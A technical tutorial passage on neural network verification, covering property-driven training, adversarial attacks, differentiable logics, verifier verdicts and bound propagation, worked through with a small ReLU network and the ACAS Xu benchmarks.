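# Training a neural network to satisfy a property and verifying that it does

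## What is trained, what is verified, and what does each step report?

Neural network verification aims to prove statements about everything a trained network can output over a stated range of inputs. Training adjusts the network until its behaviour on a set of examples looks right, and can also push it towards obeying a rule, such as "no small change to this image changes the label". Training reports the average penalty over the inputs it tried. After training, a separate program called the verifier takes the network and the rule, tries to prove that the rule holds for every input in the range, including the infinitely many not used in training, and reports a verdict on the whole range.

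### Networks, losses and gradient descent

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another, layer by layer. A very common design uses rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant, and applies relu(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative results with 0. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) writes a whole layer as Vᵢ = ReLU(Wᵢ Vᵢ₋₁ + Bᵢ), where Vᵢ₋₁ holds the previous layer's values, Wᵢ the weights and Bᵢ the constants. Such a network is piecewise linear. Its output changes linearly with its input as long as no unit switches between zero and a positive value.

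The weights start out more or less random. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones on the training examples, and gradient descent lowers that loss. It computes which small change to the weights would reduce the loss most, makes that change, and repeats this many thousands of times.

To train for a rule as well, developers add a second term to the loss. In *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025) minimise λ times the ordinary loss plus (1 − λ) times a penalty for breaking the rule, where the developer picks λ to balance the two. They evaluate the penalty at the worst input that an attack can find. An attack searches for rule-breaking inputs by following gradients, as training does, but it adjusts the input instead of the weights. The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). If the penalty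 is zero or close to it at the sampled and attacked points, the result can be called training-time satisfaction of the rule, though the attack may have missed inputs that break it.

### The form of a property

Verifiers need the rule in a precise form, which researchers call a property or specification:

for all x, P(x) implies Q(f(x))

Here f is the network, P is a condition that defines a region of inputs, and Q is a condition on the output. A counterexample is an input x in that region for which Q(f(x)) is false. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) point out in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that both conditions are usually linear. Very often P is a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each input.

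Local robustness, the property that most people meet first, is defined for one image with its correct label and a small number ε. P admits every image whose pixels each lie within ε of the original's, and Q requires the network to give its highest score to the correct label. The property covers only images near that one, so checking a classifier of handwritten digits on 100 test images takes 100 queries. Flinkow and colleagues distinguish it from a stricter-sounding property, which allows the output scores to move by at most some δ when the input moves by ε. A network can satisfy local robustness without satisfying this other property, because its scores may shift by more than δ while the correct label still scores highest.

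Other properties don't concern individual data points. The standard examples come from ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. From sensor readings about its own aircraft (the "ownship") and a nearby intruder, it selects one of five advisories: clear-of-conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Its developers first stored these decisions in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is large for certified avionics hardware. They then explored neural networks as a replacement and arrived at 45 networks that together need less than 3 megabytes, one for each combination of the previous advisory (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values).

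Each network takes five inputs: the distance to the intruder, two angles and the two speeds. It has 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers and outputs a score for each advisory. The lowest score marks the best action, the opposite of the convention for image classifiers. These networks still serve as test problems in VNN-COMP, a yearly competition in neural network verification. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, list them at about 13,000 parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

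Katz and colleagues defined ten properties for these networks. Property φ2 covers an intruder that is far away and much slower than the ownship. Its P requires a distance of at least 55,947.691 feet (about 17 kilometres), an ownship speed of at least 1,145 feet per second and an intruder speed of at most 60 feet per second, while the angles may take any value. Its Q requires that clear-of-conflict, the advisory to carry on as you are, does not receive the highest of the five scores, which would rank it as the worst option. This is a modest requirement, since the network may still score a turn as better. Katz and colleagues checked the property on the 36 networks for which the previous advisory was not clear-of-conflict.

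Earlier certification work on the collision avoidance system included tests in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues object that, because the inputs are continuous, no finite number of encounters can rule out a bad advisory between the tested ones.

### A network small enough to check by hand

ACAS Xu is too large to follow on paper. The following network has one input x between −1 and 1, two ReLUs with hand-picked weights, and one output:

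f(x) = relu(x) − 2·relu(x − 0.5)

For x below 0, both units output 0, so f(x) = 0. Between 0 and 0.5, only the unit relu(x) is active, and f(x) = x. Above 0.5, both are active, and f(x) = x − 2(x − 0.5) = 1 − x. The graph is flat at 0 up to x = 0, rises to 0.5 at x = 0.5, and falls back to 0 at x = 1.

With the region −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 as P, the property "f ≤ 0.4" is false for this network. Every x strictly between 0.4 and 0.6, a tenth of the region, is a counterexample. The property "f ≤ 0.6" is true over the same region because f peaks at 0.5.

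### From the trained network to a verdict

A developer who wants a verified network first writes down the property, since training may use it as a penalty. The developer then trains the network and freezes its weights, because a verifier's verdict applies to one particular set of weights. Retraining the network afterwards, even briefly, changes the weights, so the network needs a new verdict.

Next the developer exports the network to ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), a common storage format for trained models, and writes the property in a separate VNN-LIB file. VNN-LIB is a query language for conditions on a network's inputs and outputs, and its syntax follows the one that general-purpose logic solvers use. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) explains that the two files are kept separate so that a verifier can work directly on the model file that a product will run, without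 a re-encoded copy inside the query. The export still translates the network, however, so as Cordeiro and colleagues put it, one trains f but verifies f\*, the network that the ONNX conversion produces.

Units need care at this stage too. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* is a worked example of the whole pipeline. Its code rescales the network's weights and the limits on its inputs before the export, because the recommended verifier settings are meant for differently scaled networks. With the constants in that code, the 55,947.691 feet in φ2 becomes exactly 0.6, and the two speed limits become 0.45 and −0.45. Presumably somebody picked round numbers in the scaled units and converted them back to feet.

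For the small network, the query that tests "f ≤ 0.4" looks like this in version 2.0 of VNN-LIB, apart from an opening line with the version number:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [1])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))

(assert (>= X[0] -1.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.0))
(assert (> Y[0] 0.4))
```

Writing `real` in the query lets the verifier treat the network as a function on exact real numbers, although a computer will run it with rounded ones. The first two assertions define the region P. The last assertion, f > 0.4, is the negation of the property f ≤ 0.4.

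This reversal is standard in the field. A verifier looks for an input that meets all the assertions at once and therefore breaks the property. If it finds one, the query is satisfiable, or "sat", and the verifier returns the input. Here x = 0.5 would do, and anyone can check that f(0.5) = 0.5 exceeds 0.4. If the verifier can show that no such input exists, the query is unsatisfiable, or "unsat", and the property is proved, though newcomers tend to mistake this result for a failure. With 0.6 in place of 0.4, the query is unsatisfiable.

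VNN-LIB has no way to write "for all", so users must negate each property by hand, which Cordeiro and colleagues count among the format's weaknesses. Negating φ2 gives four conditions that must all hold, because clear-of-conflict must score at least as high as each of the other four advisories. Negating local robustness gives a list of alternatives, because it is enough for any one wrong label to score at least as high as the correct one. With ten classes, there are nine alternatives. The limits on the input take up far more room, since every pixel needs its own lower and upper bound. Cordeiro and colleagues describe a robustness query for a small image that runs to a couple of thousand lines.

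The verifier also needs a time limit. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that each problem in the competition consists of a network, a property and a timeout. Whoever proposes a set of problems chooses the timeouts, which may total at most six hours. A set of 100 problems could therefore allow 3.6 minutes for each.

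### Sound, complete and incomplete verifiers

The usefulness of a verdict depends on whether the verifier is sound and whether it is complete. A sound verifier returns "holds" only when the property does hold. A complete verifier always returns either "holds" or "violated", given enough time and memory, while an incomplete one may return "unknown". Soundness and completeness are independent. For example, a verifier that returned "unknown" to every query would be sound but useless.

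Most well-known verifiers aim to be sound, at least in theory, but SobolBox, a competition entrant, is one exception. According to the description that Kaulen and colleagues reproduce, it samples many inputs, refines the most extreme outputs it finds and checks the resulting limits against the property. Its author calls its "unsat" answers high-confidence but unsound.

Whether a method is complete often depends on the network. MathWorks describes the methods CROWN and α-CROWN as incomplete, and their extension β-CROWN as complete for networks whose only nonlinear parts are piecewise linear, such as ReLUs. Even a complete method is guaranteed to reach an answer only if it has enough time and memory. The Reluplex procedure of Katz and colleagues is complete, but it timed out on some of the ACAS Xu queries.

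On the small network, a complete verifier will eventually return "violated" for "f ≤ 0.4" and "holds" for "f ≤ 0.6". A sound but incomplete verifier never returns "holds" for "f ≤ 0.4". For "f ≤ 0.6", it may return "holds", or it may return "unknown" if its estimate of the highest possible output is too high.

| Verdict | What happened | What one may say | What does not follow |
|---|---|---|---|
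| Holds ("unsat") | The verifier ruled out every counterexample in the region | The property is true for all inputs in P, provided the verifier is sound | Anything about inputs outside P, or about a different property |
| Violated ("sat") | The verifier found an input in P whose output breaks Q | The property is false, and this input shows it | How common such inputs are, or whether the network will meet one in use |
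| Unknown | The verifier stopped with neither a proof nor a counterexample | This method did not settle the question | That the property is false, or that it is probably true |
| Timeout | The time limit expired first | The question was still open at this limit, on this hardware | That a longer run would settle it, or that it would not |

"Violated" is the easiest verdict to check, because one can run the network on the reported input and look at the output. The VNN-COMP organisers do this with ONNX Runtime, a standard program for executing ONNX files. Nobody knows the right answer to most competition problems in advance, so when two tools disagree, the organisers place the burden of proof on the tool that reported a violation. A "holds" has no comparably easy check, and accepting one usually means trusting the verifier. The scoring rules that Ladner and colleagues report reflect this. A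 correct "holds" or "violated" earns 10 points, an "unknown" or a timeout earns nothing, and a wrong verdict loses 150.

### Four verifiers

Four tools recur in this literature. α,β-CROWN, from a team led at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, combines bound propagation (computing guaranteed limits on the output, one layer at a time) with branch and bound, which splits an undecided problem into smaller cases. Marabou treats the network as a system of linear constraints plus ReLU conditions and searches for a solution by case-splitting. It began as a from-scratch rewrite of Reluplex, according to *Marabou 2.0* (2024), a system description from Stanford University. NNV, a MATLAB tool from Vanderbilt University, represents whole sets of inputs as star sets, passes them through the network, and examines the resulting set of outputs. Its current version is presented in *NNV3* by Tumlin,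 Sasaki and colleagues (2026), with co-authors at the University of Texas at Dallas. ERAN, from the SRI Lab at ETH Zurich, uses abstract interpretation, a program-analysis technique that replaces the exact set of possible values with a simpler shape that is certain to contain it.

α,β-CROWN took first place in the 2026 competition and NNV fifth; Marabou and ERAN did not enter.

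## Why does a low training loss not prove the property?

A network can still break the rule after its penalty has fallen to zero in training, so these tools are still useful afterwards. Training evaluates the penalty at a limited number of inputs and relies on an attack to pick the bad ones. The penalty is also only a numerical proxy for the rule, and the ordinary loss competes with it.

### Between the sampled points

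The small network from the previous section, f(x) = relu(x) − 2·relu(x − 0.5) on the region −1 ≤ x ≤ 1, breaks the property "f ≤ 0.4". An obvious penalty for this property is max(f(x) − 0.4, 0), which is zero wherever the property holds and otherwise equals the excess over 0.4. Suppose the training points are −1, 0 and 1. The output is 0 at all three, so the average penalty is zero and gradient descent leaves the network unchanged. At x = 0.5, between two training points, the output is 0.5 and the penalty is 0.1.

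Random points would do better here. The counterexamples fill a tenth of the region, so ten random points would all miss them with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, and a hundred almost never would. But this depends on the region having only one dimension. Images in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, have 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. If an image became a counterexample only when every pixel was in the upper half of its permitted range, a random draw would have a 1 in 2⁷⁸⁴ chance of hitting one, or roughly 1 in 10²³⁶. An attack that follows gradients might find one in a few steps, because it can change all the pixels at once.

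Averaging also hides violations. A mean penalty of 0.001 over 1,000 points may come from 999 points that satisfy the property and one that violates it by 1.

Even with more training data of the same kind, a low training loss would not prove the property. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that robustness concerns inputs outside the data set, and conclude that a network cannot learn it from data alone.

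### What an attack can miss

Adversarial training replaces the random points with points chosen for their high penalty. Ideally, each training step would find the input in the region with the highest penalty and adjust the weights to reduce the penalty there. Finding that input is about as hard as verification, so developers use PGD to search for a high-penalty input instead. PGD starts at some point in the region and takes a step along the gradient to increase the penalty. If the step leaves the region, PGD moves back to the nearest point inside. It repeats this a fixed number of times, and usually restarts from several other points.

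For any quantity that a property limits from above, the following ordering holds:

attack value ≤ true maximum ≤ verifier's bound

The attack value cannot exceed the true maximum because the attack evaluates the network at an actual input. A sound verifier's bound holds for every input, so it cannot be below the true maximum. Suppose the property is "f ≤ c". If the verifier's bound is at most c, the true maximum is too, and the property holds. If the attack value is above c, the attack has found a counterexample. An attack value below c does not prove the property, because the true maximum may still be above c.

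On the small network, an attack that starts at x = −0.5 never moves, because the gradient there is zero, and it returns the value 0. A crude upper bound is f ≤ 1, since relu(x) is at most 1 in this region and the second term only subtracts from it. The true maximum, 0.5, lies between these two values. The attack misses the violation of "f ≤ 0.4", and the bound is too loose to prove "f ≤ 0.6". A bound of 0.55 would prove "f ≤ 0.6", but no attack value could.

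Half of all starting points lie below x = 0, so a few random restarts would make this attack succeed. But restarts don't fix every failure. With a step length of 0.3, an attack that starts at 0.1 moves to 0.4, then 0.7, then back to 0.4, and so on. It jumps over the counterexamples every time, and the highest output it finds is 0.4, which does not exceed the limit. Because PGD depends so much on such settings, many researchers now use AutoPGD, a variant that needs less manual tuning.

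The general problem is called gradient masking. The network's gradients are zero, tiny or misleading where the attack searches, so the attack fails although counterexamples exist. Adversarial training can make this worse because it lowers the loss at the points the attack returns, and that loss falls just as much when the attack stops finding counterexamples as when none remain. One response, discussed in a later section, is to train on a computed upper bound on the loss, which is the right-hand side of the ordering.

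### Turning a logical rule into a penalty

A single inequality has an obvious penalty, but many properties are more complicated. Property φ2 of ACAS Xu requires clear-of-conflict to score lower than at least one of the other four advisories, which is an "or" of four comparisons. A differentiable logic is a set of rules that turns such a formula into a number with usable gradients. Training on that number is called property-driven training.

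The best-known differentiable logic made for neural networks is DL2 (Fischer, Balunović and colleagues, 2019), which is built from three rules. The loss of "a ≤ b" is max(a − b, 0), the loss of "A and B" is the sum of the two losses, and the loss of "A or B" is their product. For example, at x = 0.5 the small network outputs 0.5, so "f ≤ 0.4" has a loss of 0.1 and "f ≤ 0.3" a loss of 0.2. Their "and" has a loss of 0.3 and their "or" a loss of 0.02. A sum of non-negative numbers is zero only if all of them are zero, and a product is zero only if at least one factor is. From this, Fischer and colleagues derive their main theorem, that the loss is zero if and only if the formula is true at the point where it is evaluated. A loss close to zero carries no such guarantee, since the "or" above has a loss of only 0.02 even though both of its statements are false.

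A table in the 2025 framework paper by Flinkow and colleagues lists DL2's "and" as the product and its "or" as the sum. This must be a mistake, because the loss of an "and" would then be zero whenever either part held, and the theorem would fail.

Other differentiable logics adapt older systems. Fuzzy logics give each statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1, and training pushes that degree towards 1. Signal temporal logic (STL) is a language for rules about signals that change over time. The sign of its score shows whether a rule holds, and the size shows by how much. A newer system, quantitative linear logic (QLL), uses smooth versions of maximum and minimum, and a setting p controls how closely they follow the sharp versions. *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* (Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues, 2026) compares all of these. In the table, A and B are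 the values of two statements, and the signs for STL are flipped so that lower means truer, as in a loss.

| Logic | Value for "true" | a ≤ b | A and B | A or B | Does that value guarantee truth at the point evaluated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DL2 | 0 | max(a − b, 0) | A + B | A · B | Yes |
| Gödel (fuzzy) | 1 | 1 if a ≤ b, otherwise b | min(A, B) | max(A, B) | Yes |
| Łukasiewicz (fuzzy) | 1 | min(1 − a + b, 1) | max(A + B − 1, 0) | min(A + B, 1) | Not for "or" |
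| STL | 0 or less | a − b | smoothed maximum | smoothed minimum | Yes |
| QLL | 0 or less | a − b | (1/p) · log(eᵖᴬ + eᵖᴮ) | −(1/p) · log(e⁻ᵖᴬ + e⁻ᵖᴮ) | Not for "or", unless p is infinite |

The two exceptions are easy to reproduce. Under Łukasiewicz's rules, the "or" of two statements that are each true to degree 0.5 gets a perfect score of 1. Under QLL with p = 1, the "or" of the two false statements above, with values 0.1 and 0.2, is −0.54, which looks true. With p = 10 it is 0.07, which correctly indicates a violation.

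Gödel's minimum and maximum are faithful to the logic, but the gradient of a minimum flows through only one of its two parts, so training gets no signal about the other. Flinkow and colleagues cite a proof by Varnai and Dimarogonas that no rule for "and" can combine three desirable features: repeating a statement changes nothing, the grouping of statements doesn't matter, and improving either part always improves the score. DL2 lacks the first, since its loss for "A and A" is twice its loss for A.

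Poor gradients can also stop a search before it reaches a solution. Fischer and colleagues give the example of two numbers, x₀ and x₁, that should both equal 1. Probabilistic Soft Logic, an earlier fuzzy system, translates this into max(x₀ + x₁ − 1, 0). At x₀ = x₁ = 0.2, the gradient of that expression is zero, so a search that starts there cannot move. DL2 translates the same requirement into |x₀ − 1| + |x₁ − 1|, which slopes down towards the solution.

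### When the penalty misleads the attack

DL2's penalty for "f ≤ 0.4" is zero, with zero gradient, wherever the property holds. On the small network, an attack that tries to increase this penalty makes no progress when it starts in 90% of the region, compared with 50% for an attack that tries to increase f itself. The original DL2 algorithm avoids this problem by having the attack minimise the loss of the negated property. For "f > 0.4", that loss is max(0.4 − f, 0), plus a constant where f is exactly 0.4, and its gradient is nonzero wherever f is below 0.4 and not flat. The framework that Flinkow and colleagues use in both of their papers maximises the penalty of the property directly, so the choice of logic in that framework affects the attack as well as the training.

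In the 2026 experiments, Flinkow and colleagues trained small image classifiers with each logic, using five different random seeds. They attacked every network in two ways, once with the logic used in its training and once with QLL. For local robustness on MNIST with ε = 0.2 (on pixel values from 0 to 1), the networks trained with Gödel logic resisted the Gödel attack on 94.7% of test images but the QLL attack on only 0.3%. Anyone who tested these networks only with their own training loss would have thought them close to robust. Marabou could not prove the property for any image it tried.

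The network's gradients were informative enough for the second attack, but the loss in the first attack discarded them. This is therefore not strictly gradient masking, which is a fault of the network.

DL2 did better but showed the same pattern. On an easier property, which requires the correct label's score to stay above 0.7 for ε = 0.1, networks trained with DL2 resisted their own attack on every test image but the QLL attack on only 62.7%.

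The name of that easier property can also mislead. Researchers call it "strong classification robustness", yet it allows another label to overtake the correct one as long as the correct one stays above the threshold. Flinkow and colleagues describe ordinary local robustness as the stronger requirement. A developer could train for strong classification robustness, drive its penalty to zero, and still have a classifier that changes its answer. Cordeiro and colleagues report mismatches in the literature between the training objective and the verified property, even for simple robustness. They would like developers to write one specification and let a compiler produce both.

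### Can a loss above zero mean anything?

DL2's theorem covers a loss of exactly zero. Capucci, Atkey and colleagues (2026), in *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic*, object that a loss in practice is never exactly zero, so the theorem has little bearing on real networks. By the theorem's standard, a network with a loss of 0.001 has failed in the same way as one with a loss of 1,000. The theorem also doesn't explain why lowering the loss usually brings a network closer to obeying the rule in experiments.

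Their answer is to make the logic itself quantitative. In ordinary logic a statement either has a proof or has none. In QLL each proof has a numerical strength, and the provability of a statement is the strength of its best proof. The central result for neural networks is that, for a rule without quantifiers and at a given input x,

e^(−loss) = the degree to which the rule is provable from the network's outputs at x

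Every value of the loss therefore has a logical meaning. For "f ≤ 0.4" on the small network, the QLL loss at x = 0.5 is 0.1, which corresponds to a degree of about 0.90. At x = 0, the loss is −0.4 and the degree is about 1.49. In the sharp version of the logic (infinite p), a degree of 1 or more means that the rule holds in the ordinary sense.

This improves on "zero means true", but it applies to one input at a time. Capucci and colleagues handle "for every x in the region" outside the logic, by letting the attack choose x. They state that quantifying over a continuous region is beyond the current theory and plan to add it. Until then, the result misses any violation that the attack misses. The attack on the small network got stuck at x = −0.5. The theorem correctly assigns the rule a high degree of truth there, but the violation at x = 0.5 goes undetected.

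In their experiments, Flinkow and colleagues found that training with QLL narrowed the difference between what attacks suggested and what Marabou could prove. They say their biggest limitation is that they cannot fully explain why, and they have no bound that links the value of the loss to the truth of the property. Such a bound would save a lot of computing. Verifying only a random subset of the test images took almost nine days, while all the training took less than four.

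### Weighing the rule against accuracy

Because the penalty is only one part of the training loss, the total can reach its minimum while the network still breaks the rule.

Suppose the training data say that the output at x = 0.5 should be 0.5, while the rule demands at most 0.4. Let h be the output that the network learns there. With squared error as the ordinary loss, training minimises

λ·(h − 0.5)² + (1 − λ)·max(h − 0.4, 0)

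If λ is 0.9, the minimum lies at h ≈ 0.444, a compromise that breaks the rule. If λ is 0.8, the minimum lies at h = 0.4, so the network satisfies the rule at this point, but its output for the training example is off by 0.1. Real networks have many such conflicts at once, and nobody knows in advance which λ would resolve them all.

Flinkow and colleagues measured this trade-off in a 2025 study. They trained networks with and without a logical penalty for 100 epochs (passes through the training data) and used an algorithm to balance the two parts of the loss. They then measured constraint accuracy and constraint security on test data. Constraint accuracy is the share of inputs that satisfy the property when one input is drawn at random from the region around each test point. Constraint security is the share of inputs returned by a PGD attack that satisfy it.

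Their first experiment used MNIST and the property that no output changes by more than δ = 0.05 when each pixel changes by at most ε = 0.3. The attack used 20 steps and 30 random restarts.

| Training on MNIST | Correct labels | Random inputs that satisfy the property | Attacked inputs that satisfy it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a penalty | 99.30% | 85.64% | 0.49% |
| With DL2 | 96.96% | 98.08% | 92.38% |
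| With fuzzy logic | 86.27% | 99.15% | 92.18% |

The first row shows that random testing can mislead. The ordinary network passed on more than 85% of the random inputs but only 0.49% under attack. Training with DL2 raised the pass rate under attack to 92.38%, but it also roughly quadrupled the share of misclassified digits, from 0.70% to 3.04%. Fuzzy logic did no better under attack and reduced accuracy far more. The DL2 and fuzzy logic figures are probably a little flattering, since the paper reports whichever of the last ten epochs had the highest product of the three measures.

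The second experiment used a controller for a gliding drone modelled on the winged seeds of the Javan cucumber. The drone should descend along a straight line, and it steers by shifting its centre of mass. The network has six inputs (two velocities, the pitch angle and its rate of change, and two coordinates), hidden layers of 64 and 32 units, and one output between 0.181 and 0.193 that sets the centre of mass. Flinkow and colleagues chose this example partly because the training data for ACAS Xu are not public. They trained a separate network for each of four properties and ran the attack with 50 steps and 80 restarts.

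| Property | No penalty: random / attacked | DL2: random / attacked | Prediction error with DL2, relative to no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far above the line, pitch down | 96.88% / 34.38% | 100% / 98.44% | 1.8 times |
| Close to the line at a suitable angle, keep the output between 0.184 and 0.19 | 23.44% / 0% | 100% / 95.31% | 2.9 times |
| Just above the line, fast and pitching down quickly, pitch up | 0% / 0% | 100% / 95.31% | 3.4 times |
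| Close to the line, let the output change by at most 0.3 times the change in the input | 57.81% / 0% | 100% / 71.88% | 5.1 times |

Every network trained with DL2 satisfied its property on all the random inputs, but the attack found counterexamples for each network. The gap is widest for the last property, where more than a quarter of the attacked inputs broke a rule that no random input had broken. For that property, the drone network trained with DL2 also has a typical error of about 15% of the whole output range, compared with 3% after ordinary training. With fuzzy logic, 93.75% of the attacked inputs satisfied the rule, but the error was even larger.

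The results for the second property also show that the code did not use the swapped rules for DL2. An output cannot be both below 0.184 and above 0.19, so at least one of the two losses is always zero. Their product would therefore always be zero, and training would have had no signal. Since the result on random inputs rose from 23.44% to 100%, the code must have used the sum.

These percentages do not prove the property for any input region. On MNIST, the attack found counterexamples for 7.62% of images. For each image in the other 92.38%, either the property holds or the attack missed a counterexample. The true share of images with the property is therefore at most 92.38%, and the study gives no lower limit because Flinkow and colleagues did not run a verifier. They write in their conclusion that loss-based methods provide "(almost) no formal guarantees".

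### What random samples can establish

Testing is still useful. Flinkow and colleagues (2026) distinguish between whether a property holds, how easily an attacker can find a violation, and how often an average user will encounter one. Random sampling is a sensible way to estimate the last of these, and it works for networks of any size because it only requires running them.

If a random input breaks the rule with probability q, then n independent draws all pass with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. After n passes and no failures, we can be 95% confident that q is below roughly 3/n, so 300 passes support a failure rate under 1%. If all 1.5 million simulated encounters in the earlier tests of the aircraft system had passed, they would support a rate under about 2 in a million. The drone percentages above are all multiples of 1/64, which suggests that a score of 100% may rest on as few as 64 draws. With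 64 passes, the failure rate could still be as high as about 4.6% at the same confidence level.

These figures hold only if the draws are independent and come from the same distribution as the inputs in actual use. Most tests add uniform noise to each pixel, but few cameras produce noise like that. The developer must also have fixed the weights beforehand, without using the same draws to train the network or choose the best epoch. Finally, the figures don't apply when someone picks inputs to cause a failure, because an attacker needs only one counterexample, however rare.

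Even when all of this is true, the result limits how often violations occur but cannot rule them out. The small network violates "f ≤ 0.4999" only for x between 0.4999 and 0.5001, which is one ten-thousandth of the region. A thousand random draws would all miss this interval about 90% of the time.

Samples can prove a property if one also has a guaranteed limit on how fast the output changes between them. The small network's output changes by at most 1 unit per unit of x. Every x in the region lies within 0.5 of one of the points −1, 0 and 1, where the output is 0, so the output cannot exceed 0.5 anywhere. This proves "f ≤ 0.6" using the same three points that failed to reveal the violation of "f ≤ 0.4". But the limit on the slope came from working through the formula for every x, not from sampling, and for a larger network a program has to derive such limits from the weights. Covering the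 region with samples also becomes impractical when there are many inputs. With 784 pixels, a grid with only two values per pixel already has 2⁷⁸⁴ points. Verifiers therefore compute limits on the output for the whole region at once.

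## How does an incomplete verifier prove a property?

Such a limit proves a property only if it is tight enough. An upper limit of 0.75 on the small network's output would leave "f ≤ 0.6" undecided, because the true maximum could be on either side of 0.6. The difficulty is getting the limit low enough without taking too long. Most incomplete verifiers use bound propagation, and its versions differ in what information they pass from one layer to the next.

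### Intervals

The cheapest method gives every value in the network a lower limit l and an upper limit u, starting with the box of permitted inputs. In a weighted sum, a positive weight turns a high input into a high result, and a negative weight does the opposite. If W⁺ contains only the positive weights of a layer and W⁻ only the negative ones, the rule for z = Wx + b is:

upper limit of z = W⁺u + W⁻l + b

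lower limit of z = W⁺l + W⁻u + b

A ReLU never decreases when its input grows, so its output lies between relu(l) and relu(u).

The small network f(x) = relu(x) − 2·relu(x − 0.5) takes an input x between −1 and 1. Its first unit, relu(x), lies between 0 and 1. The input to the second unit, x − 0.5, lies between −1.5 and 0.5, so that unit's output lies between 0 and 0.5. Therefore f is at least 0 − 2·0.5 = −1 and at most 1 − 2·0 = 1. The true range is narrower, from 0 to 0.5.

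The bound of 1 is too high because it combines relu(x) = 1, which requires x to be 1, with relu(x − 0.5) = 0, which requires x to be at most 0.5. Interval arithmetic treats the two units as independent, although both depend on the same x. In a deep network, such errors build up from layer to layer. Intervals are still useful because they take little more computation than running the network, and some developers use them during training.

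### Straight lines

CROWN and DeepPoly track how each value in the network depends on the input. Two research groups developed them separately, but *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) treats them as the same analysis, which encloses each ReLU between two straight lines.

If a ReLU's input z cannot be negative, its output is simply z, and if z cannot be positive, its output is 0. In both cases one line describes the unit exactly. The remaining units, with l below 0 and u above 0, are called unstable. For these, the analysis uses

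αz ≤ relu(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The upper line connects the two ends of the ReLU's graph, at (l, 0) and (u, u). The lower line passes through the origin, and its slope α may be any number from 0 to 1.

To bound f from above, the verifier replaces each ReLU with a positive coefficient by its upper line and each ReLU with a negative coefficient by its lower line. In the small network, relu(x) has the coefficient 1 and its input lies between −1 and 1, so its upper line is 0.5x + 0.5. The other unit has the coefficient −2, so the verifier uses its lower line, α(x − 0.5). This gives

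f(x) ≤ 0.5x + 0.5 − 2α(x − 0.5) = (0.5 − 2α)x + 0.5 + α

The right-hand side is a straight line in x, so its maximum is at x = −1 or x = 1 and no search is necessary. With α = 0, the maximum is 1. With α = 0.25, the slope is zero and the bound is 0.75 for every x. Larger values of α loosen the bound, and α = 1 gives a bound of 3.

In *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, which introduced DeepPoly, Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) set α to 0 or 1, whichever leaves the smaller area between the upper and lower lines. That means α = 0 if u ≤ −l, and α = 1 otherwise. For relu(x − 0.5), u is 0.5 and −l is 1.5, so α = 0 and the bound is 1, no better than with intervals. The choice depends only on the unit's own bounds, not on how the rest of the network uses its output. Using both lower lines at once would be more precise, but Singh and colleagues allow only one because the number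 of constraints could otherwise explode in later layers.

At x = 0.5, the terms with α cancel and the right-hand side equals 0.75, so no choice of α brings the upper bound below 0.75. The true output at this point is 0.5. The difference of 0.25 comes from the upper line of relu(x), which has no adjustable slope. The verifier therefore returns "unknown" for "f ≤ 0.6", although the property holds.

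### Going back through several layers

The small network has only one hidden layer. Singh and colleagues work through a larger example with two pixels, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1. The first hidden layer computes a = relu(x₁ + x₂) and b = relu(x₁ − x₂), and one unit in the next layer receives a + b. Interval bounds give a ≤ 2 and b ≤ 2, so a + b is at most 4. Linear bounds give a ≤ 0.5(x₁ + x₂) + 1 and b ≤ 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 1. Adding these cancels x₂ and gives a + b ≤ x₁ + 2. Since x₁ is at most 1, a + b is at most 3, which is closer to the true maximum of 2.

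For a deeper network, the verifier repeats this step, which is called back-substitution:

1. Write the quantity to be bounded as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs.
2. Replace each ReLU by its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of its coefficient.
3. Replace the inputs of those ReLUs by weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs, and collect the coefficients.
4. Continue until only the network's inputs remain, then evaluate the result at the worst corner of the box.

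In the last step for local robustness, the highest value over the box is the value at the original image plus ε times the sum of the coefficients' absolute values.

The lines in step 2 depend on l and u, so the verifier must first find limits on every hidden layer, using a separate backward pass from each one. A network with twice as many layers needs twice as many passes, and each pass is twice as long on average, so the amount of computation grows roughly with the square of the depth. LeCates and Wu's tool therefore starts with intervals and runs the backward passes only where it finds unstable neurons. GPUPoly, a version of DeepPoly for graphics processors, also skips back-substitution where it can. According to *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2021), GPUPoly is as precise as DeepPoly and much faster on most networks, but no faster on networks trained with PGD.

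Many properties compare two outputs, and bounding the difference between the outputs can prove such a property even when bounding each one separately does not. In the two-pixel example, the property is that the first output always exceeds the second. DeepPoly's limits are 1 to 5.5 for the first and 0 to 2 for the second. These ranges overlap, so they don't prove the property. But the outputs are c + d + 1 and d, where c and d come from the last two ReLUs, so their difference is c + 1. Since c cannot be negative, the difference is at least 1 and the property holds. For local robustness with ten classes, verifiers therefore bound the nine differences between the correct label's score and the others.

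### Adjusting the slopes

α-CROWN doesn't fix the slopes in advance. It starts with CROWN's choice and improves it by gradient descent, the same method that trains networks, except that the weights now stay frozen and the slopes change. After every step, it moves any slope that has left the range from 0 to 1 back to the nearest end.

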